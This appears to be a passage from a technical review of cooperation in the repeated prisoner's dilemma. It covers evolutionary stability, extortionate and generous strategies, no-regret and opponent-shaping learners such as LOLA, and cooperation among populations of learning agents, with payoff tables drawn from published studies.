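Suppose a fraction a of a population always cooperates and the rest plays TFT. On average, the population responds to a newcomer's defections as a single GTFT player with q = a would, so the limits from the two-player game apply to the population as a whole. The population can therefore become exploitable as the share of unconditional cooperators grows, even if no individual player becomes more forgiving. In a very long game with the standard payoffs, a newcomer that always defects does better than the residents once more than half of them cooperate unconditionally. A newcomer that alternates between defecting and cooperating does better than the residents once more than a third of them cooperate unconditionally.

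Always-defect players then displace the unconditional cooperators first. If many tit-for-tat (TFT) players are left, they take over again once the unconditional cooperators are gone. If chance has already made TFT rare, the whole population ends up defecting.

Conditional cooperation can recover if a few reciprocators arrive together. When δ is 0.9, a tit-for-tat (TFT) player averages 0.9 points against an always-defect player, slightly less than the 1 point that defectors earn from each other, but it earns 3 with another TFT player. TFT does better than always-defect once it makes up about 6% of the population. At δ = 0.95, the threshold is under 3%.

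In Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 simulation, the one that ended close to (1, 1/3), strategies near always-defect spread first, while there were cooperators to exploit. When those ran out, a small surviving group of TFT-like players took over, which was necessary for cooperation to get started. More generous strategies, which lost less to errors, then replaced them.

That simulation included only reactive strategies, which cannot respond to their own last move. In 1993 Nowak and Sigmund also included strategies that can, let new ones appear by mutation, and found that win-stay lose-shift did best in most of their long runs. It succeeds because it exploits unconditional cooperators. If a win-stay lose-shift player defects by mistake against one of them, it earns 5, so it keeps defecting until the next error. When errors are rare, it averages about 4 against an unconditional cooperator, which averages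 about 1.5. Since win-stay lose-shift players earn almost 3 with each other, unconditional cooperators cannot become common among them and allow defectors to spread.

Binmore draws a harsher conclusion from longer simulations by Daniel Probst, in which strategies like TFT succeeded early but "mean machines" eventually won. A simple mean machine plays win-stay lose-shift but opens with a defection. When two of them meet, both defect in the first round, which shows that neither can be exploited, and they cooperate from then on. Against an unconditional cooperator, a mean machine defects in every round. The winning strategies still cooperate conditionally, but they lack niceness, the first of Axelrod's four properties.

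Defecting at the start can also protect cooperation when players can leave. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, study players who follow a fixed sequence of moves and start again whenever their moves differ. If the sequence began with cooperation, a defector could earn 5 points, restart and earn 5 again. Every stable cooperative sequence therefore starts with mutual defection, which must last at least two rounds with the standard payoffs. The simulated populations often settled on sequences with more initial defection than necessary, which lowered everyone's payoffs.

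Whichever strategy becomes common, mutation eventually introduces one that undermines it. Lorens Imhof, Drew Fudenberg and Martin Nowak showed in 2005 that a finite population with only always-defect, TFT and always-cooperate cycles from the first to the second to the third and back again. Under some conditions, though, the population plays TFT almost all the time. In later work on reactive strategies, Imhof and Nowak removed strategies one at a time to see what each contributed. TFT helped cooperation get started only weakly, while always-cooperate strongly helped defection.

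Julián García and Matthijs van Veelen generalised the pattern, which they called indirect invasion. A neutral newcomer drifts into the population and gives a second newcomer an advantage it would not have had against the original residents. They proved that if the game is likely enough to continue, every equilibrium of the repeated dilemma, including universal defection, can be invaded this way. Suspicious TFT can drift into a population of constant defectors because it always defects against them. A player that opens with cooperation and tolerates one defection can then earn 3 points a round with the suspicious players from the second round on.

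### Extortionate and generous strategies

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player with a memory of one round can do something that game theorists had overlooked for decades. It can fix a linear relation between its own long-run payoff and its opponent's, whatever the opponent does. Writing s_X for its own average and s_Y for the opponent's, an extortionate strategy enforces

s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P), with χ > 1.

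With χ = 3, the extortioner's surplus over the mutual-defection payoff is always three times its opponent's. One strategy that achieves this with the standard payoffs cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being cheated, 7/26 after cheating, and 0 after mutual defection. An opponent that always cooperates averages 1.91 against it, while the extortioner averages 3.73. Always defecting would earn the opponent only 1, so an opponent that adapts to its own payoff has reason to cooperate despite the unequal payoffs.

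Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin described the generous counterpart in 2013, which replaces P with R:

s_X − R = χ(s_Y − R), with χ > 1.

Both players now earn less than the mutual-cooperation payoff unless they cooperate fully, and the generous player falls further short. For χ = 2, a suitable strategy always cooperates after mutual cooperation or after it alone defected, and cooperates with probability 1/8 after only the opponent defected and 1/4 after mutual defection. TFT corresponds to χ = 1 in both formulas because it keeps the two players' average payoffs equal.

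Solving the equations for each pair gives these long-run average payoffs. Each row lists the payoffs to the strategy named on the left.

| Strategy | Against extortionate (χ = 3) | Against generous (χ = 2) | Against always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionate | 1 | 2.2 | 1 |
| Generous | 1.4 | 3 | 0.78 |
| Always-defect | 1 | 1.89 | 1 |

An extortioner beats a generous player by 2.2 points to 1.4. But two extortioners each demand three times the other's surplus over 1 point, which is possible only if neither has any, so each earns 1. Two generous players earn 3 each. Selection depends on total earnings, and in a large population a common strategy earns most of its points against its own kind. If everyone in a population of these two strategies plays everyone else, the extortioner earns more when there are only two players, but the generous strategy earns more at every possible mix when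 there are five or more.

The generous strategy has a harder time displacing always-defect. A lone generous player among constant defectors earns 0.78, while they earn 1. Extortioners can help because they earn the same as the defectors and so can spread among them by chance. Once extortioners are common, a generous newcomer earns 1.4 from them, while they earn 1 from one another. Extortion can therefore lead a population out of defection, even though extortion itself does not last.

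Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018) sort successful strategies into partners and rivals. A partner never defects first, and if it earns less than R, so does its opponent. A rival never earns less than its opponent. GTFT is a partner if its forgiveness is below the limit, while extortionate strategies and always-defect are rivals. TFT is both when nobody makes mistakes. They argue that small populations and short games favour rivals, while large populations and lasting relationships favour partners.

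Tournament results fit this, because a round robin also scores strategies by total points. When Knight and colleagues added Stewart and Plotkin's strategies to Axelrod's second tournament, the generous strategy with χ = 2 came first, GTFT third and TFT fourth. Other strategies that enforce a linear relation were scattered through the ranking.

### Three ways to measure stability

If every strategy can eventually be displaced, "stable" has to mean something weaker than permanent, such as resistant to direct invasion. We can check this resistance by comparing payoffs for one newcomer at a time, and GTFT below its limit passes this test against always-defect. But the test does not measure how large an invasion the strategy can survive, or account for drift that may have weakened the population beforehand.

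In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) uses simulations to estimate another measure, the share of time a population spends cooperating. His players use randomised strategies that remember one or two rounds. In each generation, they either copy others, with a probability that depends on the difference in payoff, or switch to a new strategy drawn at random. In one set of runs, the players faced a donation game in which the cost of cooperating was 95% of the benefit it provided, so GTFT could safely forgive only 5% of defections. With 1,000 players, strong selection and mutation rates between 0.5% and 5%, the population cooperated nearly all the time. When the mutation rate was below 0.01%, it spent more time defecting than cooperating.

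Nowak found that cooperation usually ended because reciprocators had drifted into being too lenient. Frequent mutation slowed this drift in large populations by maintaining a mixture of strategies, but it shortened the cooperative periods in populations of 100. The finding builds on *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023), by Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, which covered only small populations and the donation game.

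The result depends on how new strategies arise. Two-thirds of the probabilities in a new strategy were at their minimum or maximum, which made clear-cut rules like tit-for-tat much more common. The process worked far less well when mutations were evenly distributed. The main simulations also assumed endless games and almost no errors.

How quickly cooperation recovers is a separate question from how long it lasts. In Axelrod's experiments with strategies that evolved against each other, cooperation first declined from a random start, then began to recover after ten or twenty generations as reciprocators met one another. Nowak's defecting populations recovered only after mutation produced a cluster of TFT-like players, which took longer when mutation was rarer. If many firms deployed copies of the same trained policy, their population would have little of the variety that sped up this recovery.

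## What happens when one of the two players learns

In the evolutionary models, players copy whoever earns most or pick up a new strategy by chance. A learning agent instead adjusts its policy to the partner it is playing. The simplest case pairs a learner with a player whose strategy never changes, and the outcome depends on which one is the conditional cooperator.

### A fixed reciprocator and a learner

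Suppose the fixed player uses tit-for-tat (TFT). Its next move depends only on the learner's last move, so the learner faces only two situations, with its partner about to either cooperate or retaliate. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation, will find the best response if it tries every action often enough.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the learner's best response to TFT depends on δ, the weight it gives to the next round. The learner does best by always defecting if δ is below 1/4, by alternating between defecting and cooperating if δ is between 1/4 and 2/3, and by always cooperating if δ is above 2/3. When δ is 0.9, steady cooperation earns 30 points in total, compared with 29.3 for a single defection followed by cooperation and 14 for permanent defection. A patient learner therefore comes to cooperate with TFT purely out of self-interest.

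A learner has less incentive to cooperate with a more forgiving partner. If a generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) player forgives as often as the safe limit allows, the learner no longer earns more by cooperating steadily.

### Learners that defect against tit-for-tat

Many learning algorithms do not estimate long-run values. Their designers judge them by regret, which is how much more the learner would have earned by playing the best single action in every round if the opponent's moves had stayed the same. A no-regret algorithm's average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on. Examples are multiplicative weights and EXP3, which gradually shift probability towards actions that have earned more.

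In the prisoner's dilemma, this standard rules out cooperation. Whenever the learner cooperates, defecting in that round would have earned at least 1 more point, so its regret is at least as large as the number of times it cooperated. If average regret vanishes, so does the share of rounds in which it cooperates, even against TFT. Against TFT, the learner ends up with about 1 point a round when it could have had 3.

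But TFT would have moved differently if the learner had. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that ordinary regret evaluates an alternative strategy against the opponent's responses to the learner's original moves. They propose policy regret, which compares the learner's earnings with what it would have earned if the opponent had responded to the alternative. The table applies both measures to 1,000 rounds against TFT, with always cooperating and always defecting as the alternatives.

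| Learner's play | Points earned | Best fixed action if TFT's moves stay the same | Ordinary regret | Best fixed action if TFT responds | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Always defect | 1,004 | 1,004 | 0 | 3,000 | 1,996 |

No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent. An opponent could punish the learner forever for its first move, which the learner made before it had any information about which move to avoid. Grim trigger similarly punishes a learner forever for trying defection once to see what happens.

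If the opponent remembers only a limited number of rounds, though, Arora and colleagues show that a simple change to an ordinary algorithm is enough. The learner repeats each action for a batch of rounds and treats the batch's average payoff as the result of a single round. Suppose a learner facing TFT uses batches of three rounds. After a batch of cooperation, cooperating again averages 3 and defecting averages 2.33. After a batch of defection, cooperating averages 2 and defecting averages 1. Cooperation is better in both cases, so the same no-regret algorithm that always ended up defecting now has to cooperate almost all the time. The general method needs longer batches as the game gets longer, and it learns more slowly than the original algorithm.

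The two kinds of regret can conflict even more sharply. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) constructs an opponent against which every sequence of moves has high regret by at least one of the two measures. It also proves that the conflict disappears if both players use no-regret algorithms that respond only slightly to the last few rounds, as multiplicative weights and EXP3 do. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, two such learners both defect, and their policy regret is low because neither would respond to a short spell of cooperation.

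### Extorting a player that adapts

If the conditional cooperator is the one that learns, and it values long-run payoffs as the patient learner above does, a fixed opponent can teach it to cooperate on bad terms. The extortionate strategy described earlier, with χ = 3, always gets three times as much of the surplus over mutual defection as its opponent. The table shows what happens as a learner that began by always defecting gradually raises its probability of cooperating in each round.

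| Share of rounds in which the learner cooperates | Learner's average | Extortioner's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 1.28 | 1.83 |
| 50% | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| 75% | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| 100% | 1.91 | 3.73 |

Each increase in cooperation raises the learner's payoff, so a learner that tries to raise its own payoff cooperates more and more until it does so in every round. The extortioner only needs to keep playing the same strategy, without knowing how the learner works or responding to its progress.

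A learner gains less from cooperating when the extortioner demands more. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (Chen, Geng and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for what an unconditional cooperator earns with these payoffs, 1 + 10/(3χ + 2), where χ is the extortion factor. At χ = 10, the cooperator earns 1.31, only 0.31 more than it would by always defecting. A learner with noisy feedback or little time may never discover such a small gain.

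### Leading a no-regret learner

Extortion does not work on the no-regret learners described above, because they defect whatever the partner does. In other games, an opponent that plans ahead can exploit them in a different way. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) measures how much such an opponent, the leader, can gain. The benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the amount the leader would earn if it publicly committed to a possibly randomised strategy and the other player chose its best reply.

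They prove that a leader can get an average payoff arbitrarily close to this value against a no-regret learner if none of the learner's actions is redundant (never better than some mixture of the others). The leader commits to a strategy very close to the Stackelberg one, adjusted so that the learner has a single best reply. Any other reply then gives the learner a lower payoff, so a no-regret learner can choose one only in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero.

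In the monthly discount example, suppose both agents must claim a whole number of units from 1 to 9. If the leader claims 9 every month, the learner can either claim 1 or get nothing, so a no-regret learner soon claims 1 almost every time. This meets the no-regret standard, even though the leader gets nine-tenths of the gain.

A leader can sometimes earn more than the Stackelberg value against mean-based learners, which nearly always choose the action with the best total payoff so far. Multiplicative weights and the usual versions of EXP3 are both mean-based. Deng and colleagues give an example in which the leader has two actions and the learner has three. When the small parameter in their game is 0.01, the payoffs are as follows, with the leader's first in each pair.

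| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. In a 1,000-round game, suppose the leader plays Top for the first 500 rounds. The learner settles on Left, whose total by then is 5, compared with 0 for Right and −500 for Middle. The leader then switches to Bottom. Left's total falls below zero after a few rounds, and the learner moves to Right. Middle is now the learner's best reply, but its total takes another 500 rounds to recover. Meanwhile, the leader earns 2 points a round, so it averages about 1 over the whole game. The learner averages about 0, although it could have earned 1 a round in the second half by playing Middle.

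The learner has almost no ordinary regret here, because no single action would have done noticeably better over all 1,000 rounds. Its mistake was playing Right in the rounds where Middle was better. Swap regret captures this kind of mistake by measuring, for each action the learner used, how much more a different action would have earned in those particular rounds. Deng and colleagues prove that a leader cannot average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner whose swap regret vanishes. The same limit applies against any no-regret learner if the learner has only two actions or if the players' payoffs always add up to the same total.

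Low swap regret is also necessary for this protection. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any algorithm without it, there is a game in which a leader gains substantially more than the Stackelberg value, though the leader needs an enormous number of actions. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) reports that no algorithm does better in the long run than a no-swap-regret one against every possible leader. Some common algorithms do not meet this standard. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) reports that in certain games another algorithm is preferable to multiplicative weights whatever the leader wants.

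Researchers call learners with low swap regret "non-manipulable", but this doesn't guarantee them a fair deal. In the discount example the Stackelberg value is 9, so the cap leaves the learner with only one unit. The protection is also weaker in settings that resemble real negotiations. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that the leader's extra gain can take a very long time to disappear, and that games with private information or several successive moves require stronger conditions than low swap regret. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) explains that if the learner has a limited budget, as a purchasing agent usually would, no algorithm can guarantee even low ordinary regret against an arbitrary sequence of opposing moves, because the learner can't know whether to spend now or save.

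Leaders also face limits. Finding the best plan against a known learner can be computationally hard, according to *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026). In the discount example, however, a strong negotiator does not need the best plan, because claiming 9 every month is enough. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the leader earns less than the Stackelberg value.

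### Shaping how the other player learns

A leader that knows exactly how its opponent learns can work out its plan in advance. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, built similar foresight into neural network training. Their method, LOLA, was the first deep-learning form of opponent shaping, in which an agent updates its strategy partly to influence what the other agent learns.

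Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' policy parameters, and V₁ and V₂ their expected total payoffs. An ordinary, or naive, learner changes its parameters in the direction that most increases its own payoff, treating the other agent as fixed:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + α∇₁V₁,

where ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to θ₁ and α is the step size. A LOLA agent instead tries to maximise its payoff after the other agent has taken one naive learning step of size η. This adds a term to the update:

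θ₁ ← θ₁ + α[∇₁V₁ + η(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂].

In the added term, ∇₂V₁ measures how agent 1 benefits from changes in agent 2's parameters, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1's parameters affect the direction in which agent 2 learns.

A donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 shows why LOLA favours reciprocity. Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability p after agent 2 cooperates and q after agent 2 defects, with both set to 0.5, and agent 2 cooperates in half the rounds. Naive learning lowers p and q at the same rate, 0.5, because cooperating reduces agent 1's payoff and agent 2 is assumed not to react. The LOLA term adds 9η to the rate of change of p and subtracts 9η from that of q, because a larger gap between them gives agent 2 more reason to cooperate. With η = 0.2, p rises at a rate of 1.3 and q falls at a rate of 2.3, moving agent 1 towards TFT.

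Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated dilemma where mutual cooperation earns −1 a round and mutual defection −2. In 50 training runs with exact gradients, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and mostly played like TFT. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, the LOLA average fell slightly to −1.17. In the Coin Game, agents move around a grid and hurt each other by collecting coins of the other's colour. Naive learners took coins of either colour, but about 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. This share fell to about 60% when LOLA agents had to infer the other agent's policy from its behaviour.

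Against a naive learner, LOLA averaged −1.28 and its opponent −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners, but the LOLA agent got about three-fifths of the combined gain. LOLA thus made its opponent more cooperative but also exploited it. Foerster and colleagues found that a more sophisticated version, which assumed that its opponent used LOLA, gained nothing against an ordinary LOLA agent. They left open whether an opponent could exploit LOLA by searching more widely than gradient methods do.

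Later methods tried to look further ahead or depend less on how the networks represent their policies. *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) describes three of them. POLA makes LOLA's updates independent of how the policy is parameterised, M-FOS treats each complete game as one step in a larger game of influencing the opponent, and Good Shepherd trains against an opponent that learns its best response. The paper also showed that a search-based opponent could exploit agents trained with POLA, which anticipate only a few of an opponent's learning steps. Its own method trains the agent against a network that approximates the best response, and the search-based opponent cooperated fully with the resulting agents.

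### A learner that cares about both payoffs

LOLA agents still maximise only their own payoff. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) keeps the learning method simple and changes its objective. Each player's strategy responds to both players' last moves. Occasionally, a player considers a slightly altered version of its strategy. A selfish learner adopts the new version only if it increases the learner's own payoff.

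Under the alternative rule, fairness-mediated team learning (FMTL), a player usually accepts changes that raise the sum of the two players' payoffs when those payoffs are close. When they are far apart, the player is more likely to look for changes that reduce the difference. In a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, only about 6% of pairs of selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation, and most ended in mutual defection. When just one of the two players used FMTL, nearly all pairs cooperated.

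This worked even when both players began by always defecting. Their payoffs were then equal but low, so the FMTL player tried cooperating occasionally. This lowered its payoff at first, but it then found ways to cooperate conditionally, so that the selfish player earned more by cooperating. Two selfish learners that began by always defecting never stopped, because neither would accept the temporary loss.

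McAvoy and colleagues then measured how much each learning rule earned after a given number of learning steps, and let the more successful rule spread. With fewer than about 20 steps, selfish learning won, because FMTL players had lost out by cooperating early and had not yet made up the loss. After about 60 steps, FMTL took over even if it began with only 0.1% of the population. FMTL needed to aim for both a higher total payoff and equal payoffs. Players that cared only about the total became unconditional cooperators, and their selfish partners exploited them. Players that cared only about equality often settled for equal but low payoffs.

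Selfish learning could still survive in some other games, such as those where two selfish learners already reached an efficient result but divided it unevenly. FMTL divided the payoffs more fairly in those games but did not raise their average, so it had no evolutionary advantage. This is a significant limitation for bargaining, where many unequal divisions are efficient.

Fairness also changes how a learner responds to extortion. A selfish learner earns most by cooperating fully against both extortionate and generous strategies, but in simulations, FMTL learners did not fully cooperate with extortioners. The researchers compared this with an earlier experiment in which people unknowingly played against a computer. In the first three rounds, people cooperated 31.3% of the time. By the last three, cooperation had risen to 85.4% against a strongly generous program but only to 33.3% against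 a strongly extortionate one, although cooperating was just as profitable in both cases. The difference disappeared when people knew they were playing a computer, so they seem to have been refusing unfair treatment from what they thought was another person.

### Refusing to bend

A player who refuses an extortioner earns less in the short run, but can earn more later if the extortioner also adapts. Chen and Fu (2023) study fixed strategies they call unbending in *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics*. Against an unbending player, an extortioner always earns less if it increases χ, its share of the surplus relative to its opponent's, so its best choice is χ = 1, an even split.

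One example is PSO Gambler, a strategy that an optimisation algorithm found. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation, cooperates with probability 0.52 after being cheated and 0.12 after mutual defection, and always defects after it has cheated. With the standard payoffs, greater extortion pays against an unconditional cooperator but not against PSO Gambler:

| χ | Extortioner against always-cooperate | Extortioner against PSO Gambler | PSO Gambler's own average |
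|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 3.31 | 2.14 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 1.99 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.84 | 1.08 |

If the extortioner sticks to χ = 3, PSO Gambler earns 1.30 a round by refusing to give in, but it could earn 1.91 by giving in. A player that refuses is therefore betting that the other side will learn. In a negotiation between two companies, that would be a poor bet against an agent whose policy was fixed before deployment, although refusing might influence the next version of that agent.

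Chen and Fu also let the opponent choose any reactive strategy in the donation game. When b is at least 1.62 times c, the opponent's best choice against one broad class of unbending strategies is always to reciprocate cooperation. A learner may not find this choice, however. In one of their examples, with b = 3 and c = 1, a learner earns 2 by cooperating and 1.29 by always defecting. But if it starts by always defecting, any small increase in cooperation lowers its payoff, so a learner that accepts only small improvements keeps defecting. GTFT below its forgiveness limit does not create this problem, because the learner's payoff rises steadily with the share of rounds in which it cooperates.

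When both players learn, one can end up permanently exploited. In *Exploitation by asymmetry of information reference in coevolutionary learning*, Fujimoto and Kaneko (2021) paired a learner that could respond to both players' last moves with one that could respond only to its opponent's. Against a fixed opponent, the learner with more information improved more slowly but eventually earned more. When the two learned against each other from 10,000 random starting points, the learner with less information usually exploited the other. Because the better-informed player could take its own last move into account, it sometimes became more generous after the opponent defected. The opponent then learned to take advantage of that generosity, and the unequal outcome persisted even though both players kept trying to increase their own payoffs.

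## What happens when the whole population learns

When only two players learn, one can end up permanently exploited. In a population, each agent has many partners, and they all change their strategies while it changes its own. Two recent lines of research find that purely selfish learners can reach cooperation if the population is varied enough, but the two lines define variety differently and give different reasons why it helps.

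### Fast and slow learners

Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents that started with random reactive strategies (p, q). In each learning step, every agent played an endless donation game with b = 1 and c = 1/2 against everyone in the population. It then moved its p and q in whatever direction most improved its average payoff. All probabilities stayed between 0.001 and 0.999, which has the same effect as a small error rate.

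In one simulation, every agent had a learning rate of 0.2, and all of them ended up defecting, with payoffs near zero. In another, where the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, the agents approached generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) and earned nearly as much as they would have under full cooperation.

At first, every agent in both populations became less forgiving, lowering both p and q. This happened because random strategies are, on average, no more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection, so cooperating with them lowers an agent's payoff by c and brings no return. The fast learners were soon defecting almost all the time.

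Once defectors were common, the slower agents' q began to fall much faster than their p. An agent that plays a constant defector uses q in nearly every round but hardly ever uses p, because there is almost no cooperation to respond to. In a population of constant defectors, q falls 999 times as fast as p. Slow learners that had started with a high p still had most of it at this point, and from then on they lost almost none of it while becoming less forgiving, so they ended up close to tit-for-tat (TFT).

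Eventually every agent in both populations had the lowest possible q, a stage that Wolfe and Plotkin call the transient unforgiving state. The equal-rate population had the higher average p at this stage, but none of its agents had a p as high as the slow learners' in the varied-rate population. This difference determined the outcome. When the researchers gave the varied-rate population equal, sufficiently low learning rates from this point on, it still reached GTFT. When they gave the equal-rate population varied rates, it still ended in defection.

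In the varied population, the TFT-like agents became more forgiving first, because they gained from cooperating with each other. Their presence then made reciprocity profitable for the defectors too. By step 5,800, every agent had the highest possible p, and the average q had risen to 0.41.

The slow learners bear the losses in this recovery. While a slow learner's q is still 0.5, it loses 0.25 points a round to every constant defector it meets. A company that cared only about its own results would want its agent to learn quickly, even though the whole population benefits if some agents learn slowly.

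### When reciprocity spreads

Wolfe and Plotkin's first theorem gives conditions under which a population in the unforgiving state moves towards TFT or constant defection. Each partner whose degree of reciprocity exceeds c/b strengthens an agent's incentive to raise p, and every other partner weakens it.

If the incentive is positive for an agent that always defects, it is positive for every other agent too. Each learning step then makes the population more reciprocal, which preserves the incentive, so all the agents reach TFT in a finite number of steps. In a population of only TFT players and constant defectors, with c/b = 1/2, this happens when more than about a third of the agents play TFT.

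The theorem also guarantees that everyone will end up defecting if even a generous overestimate of the incentive is negative. This condition is very hard to meet. At the simulation's error rate, it fails with just one TFT player among 2,499 constant defectors, although the population may well end up defecting anyway.

The theorem guarantees TFT only if q stays fixed at its minimum. Agents free to change q would start to forgive before they reached TFT, because forgiving also raises an agent's payoff once its partners are reciprocal enough. Neither simulated population met the condition for defection or the condition for TFT when it entered the unforgiving state. The equal-rate population met the condition for defection by step 1,900, while the varied population became more forgiving before it had met the condition for TFT. The theorem explains what pushes a population toward defection or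 TFT, but the evidence that free agents reach GTFT comes from the simulations.

### A resting point that is easily disturbed

The second theorem shows that when everyone has the highest possible p, all the agents stop changing their forgiveness, q, only when everyone's q equals 1 − c/b − ε, or 0.499 here. Raising q, like raising p, benefits an agent only against partners above the c/b threshold. Less forgiving agents benefit more from highly reciprocal partners, so if agents differ in q, at least one can gain by changing it.

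This value is the limit on safe forgiveness, where a partner earns the same whatever it does. Agents in a population exactly at GTFT therefore gain nothing by changing strategy, but nothing returns the population to GTFT after a disturbance. In the simulation, some very forgiving agents lowered their p as the average q approached the limit, because their partners had become lenient enough to exploit. The rest of the population responded by forgiving less, and all but one of the exploiters returned to the highest p.

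After 25,000 steps, that last agent still had a p of only 0.68. To see what would happen next, Wolfe and Plotkin took a weighted sample of 125 agents, multiplied their learning rates by 100 and ran ten billion more steps. All of them ended very close to GTFT, but not exactly at it.

They also tested how populations at GTFT respond to shocks. They ran 500 simulations with equal rates and 500 with varied rates, each with 250 agents. In each simulation, they moved between 1% and 100% of the agents to random strategies within 0.01 of GTFT. Every agent returned to the highest p in all the simulations with varied rates, but no agent did in any simulation with equal rates.

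The varied populations recovered from the shocks, but even a tiny disturbance can push them away from GTFT. They return because slow learners again keep a high p while the others change. The shocks were small, and the mutations that sustain cycles of cooperation and defection in evolving populations are a harder test because they can introduce completely different strategies.

Wolfe and Plotkin found that populations with more variation in learning rates could cooperate at lower ratios of b to c, where cooperation is less valuable, although at some ratios no amount of variation was enough. With 1,000 agents, the ratio and the amount of variation almost completely determined the outcome. With only 10, the same conditions could lead to either cooperation or defection, depending on the random starting strategies. A market with a handful of trained negotiators would be closer to the 10-agent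 case.

### Luck and exploration

Random changes to the agents' strategies can replace varied learning rates. The table compares the simulations with and without this noise, which Wolfe and Plotkin added to p and q at every step.

| Learners | Learning rates | Standard deviation of the noise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Equal | None | Constant defection |
| Population | Varied | None | Close to GTFT |
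| Population | Equal | 0.01 or 0.05 | Spread around GTFT |
| 1,000 isolated pairs | Equal | 0.001 | 98.9% of pairs cooperate less than 5% of the time |

The other 1.1% of pairs stayed close to full cooperation. Noise seems to help a population much more than a pair. But the pairs had at most a tenth as much noise, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having more partners.

Other research shows that pairs of agents can benefit from randomness when they have a different set of strategies to choose from. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied two agents that estimate the long-run value of each move and can respond to both players' last moves. These agents can therefore learn win-stay lose-shift, which Wolfe and Plotkin's reactive agents cannot.

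Barfuss and Meylahn first calculated how the agents would learn if chance played no part after the start. At most 40–50% of starting points led to win-stay lose-shift, the only stable pair of strategies that cooperated robustly. When the agents instead learned from limited batches of actual play, so that chance affected what they learned, the share rose to over 80%. Barfuss and Meylahn suspect that chance dislodges pairs from defection more easily than from win-stay lose-shift.

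Tit-for-tat (TFT) was not stable in the model. A patient learner facing TFT does best by always cooperating, even after its partner defects by accident, so it has no reason to retaliate. Two TFT players that keep learning would therefore both tend to lose the retaliation that protected them.

The payoffs also made cooperation easier than in Axelrod's tournaments. On a scale where mutual cooperation earns 1 and mutual defection 0, the temptation payoff in Barfuss and Meylahn's main example was 1.5. With little exploration, win-stay lose-shift is then stable if δ is above 1/2. Axelrod's payoffs, which most of the tournament literature uses, correspond to a temptation of 2 on this scale. Win-stay lose-shift would then require δ to be above 1, so the cooperative outcome would not be stable.

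Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, also found that pairs of Q-learners could settle on something like win-stay lose-shift. The agents had to value future rewards highly and change their estimates slowly, so that old experience still counted. Otherwise they became tolerant of each other's defections, and cooperation collapsed. Similarly, in Nowak's evolving populations, reciprocators drifted into leniency before defectors spread. Among the Q-learners, exploration (occasional random moves) had no consistent effect.

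In an older model, a single accidental move could be enough to start cooperation. Tanabe and Masuda (2011), in *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels*, simulated players that repeat a move if it earns more than they have come to expect. Two players with low expectations were satisfied with mutual defection and kept defecting. But if one cooperated by accident, its partner earned the temptation payoff and came to expect more than mutual defection could provide. The two could then learn to cooperate if their expectations adjusted slowly enough.

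Too much exploration can undo this benefit. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied two agents whose behaviour changes their environment. In the prosperous state, they play a prisoner's dilemma with b = 5 and c = 1. Any defection moves them to a degraded state in which both earn nothing, and they have a 5% chance of leaving it each round.

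The agents received a bonus for keeping their choices random, which gradually weakened any strong preference for one move. When they valued the future highly and the bonus was small, about half of the starting points led to cooperation. With a moderate bonus, all of them did, because random choices kept the agents from getting stuck in defection. With a large bonus, cooperation weakened because the agents could no longer maintain a strong preference for it.

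In this game, the punishment for defection comes from the environment: both agents lose an average of 20 rounds. The agents respond to their current state and don't remember who defected. Exploration can help learners find cooperation, but they need a separate incentive to maintain it.

### Agents that adapt during a game

The learners described so far change their strategies gradually over many rounds or games. Neural networks that process the whole history of play can also adapt within a single game, without any change to their trained weights. This is called in-context learning, and it means each agent can learn both during a game and through training.

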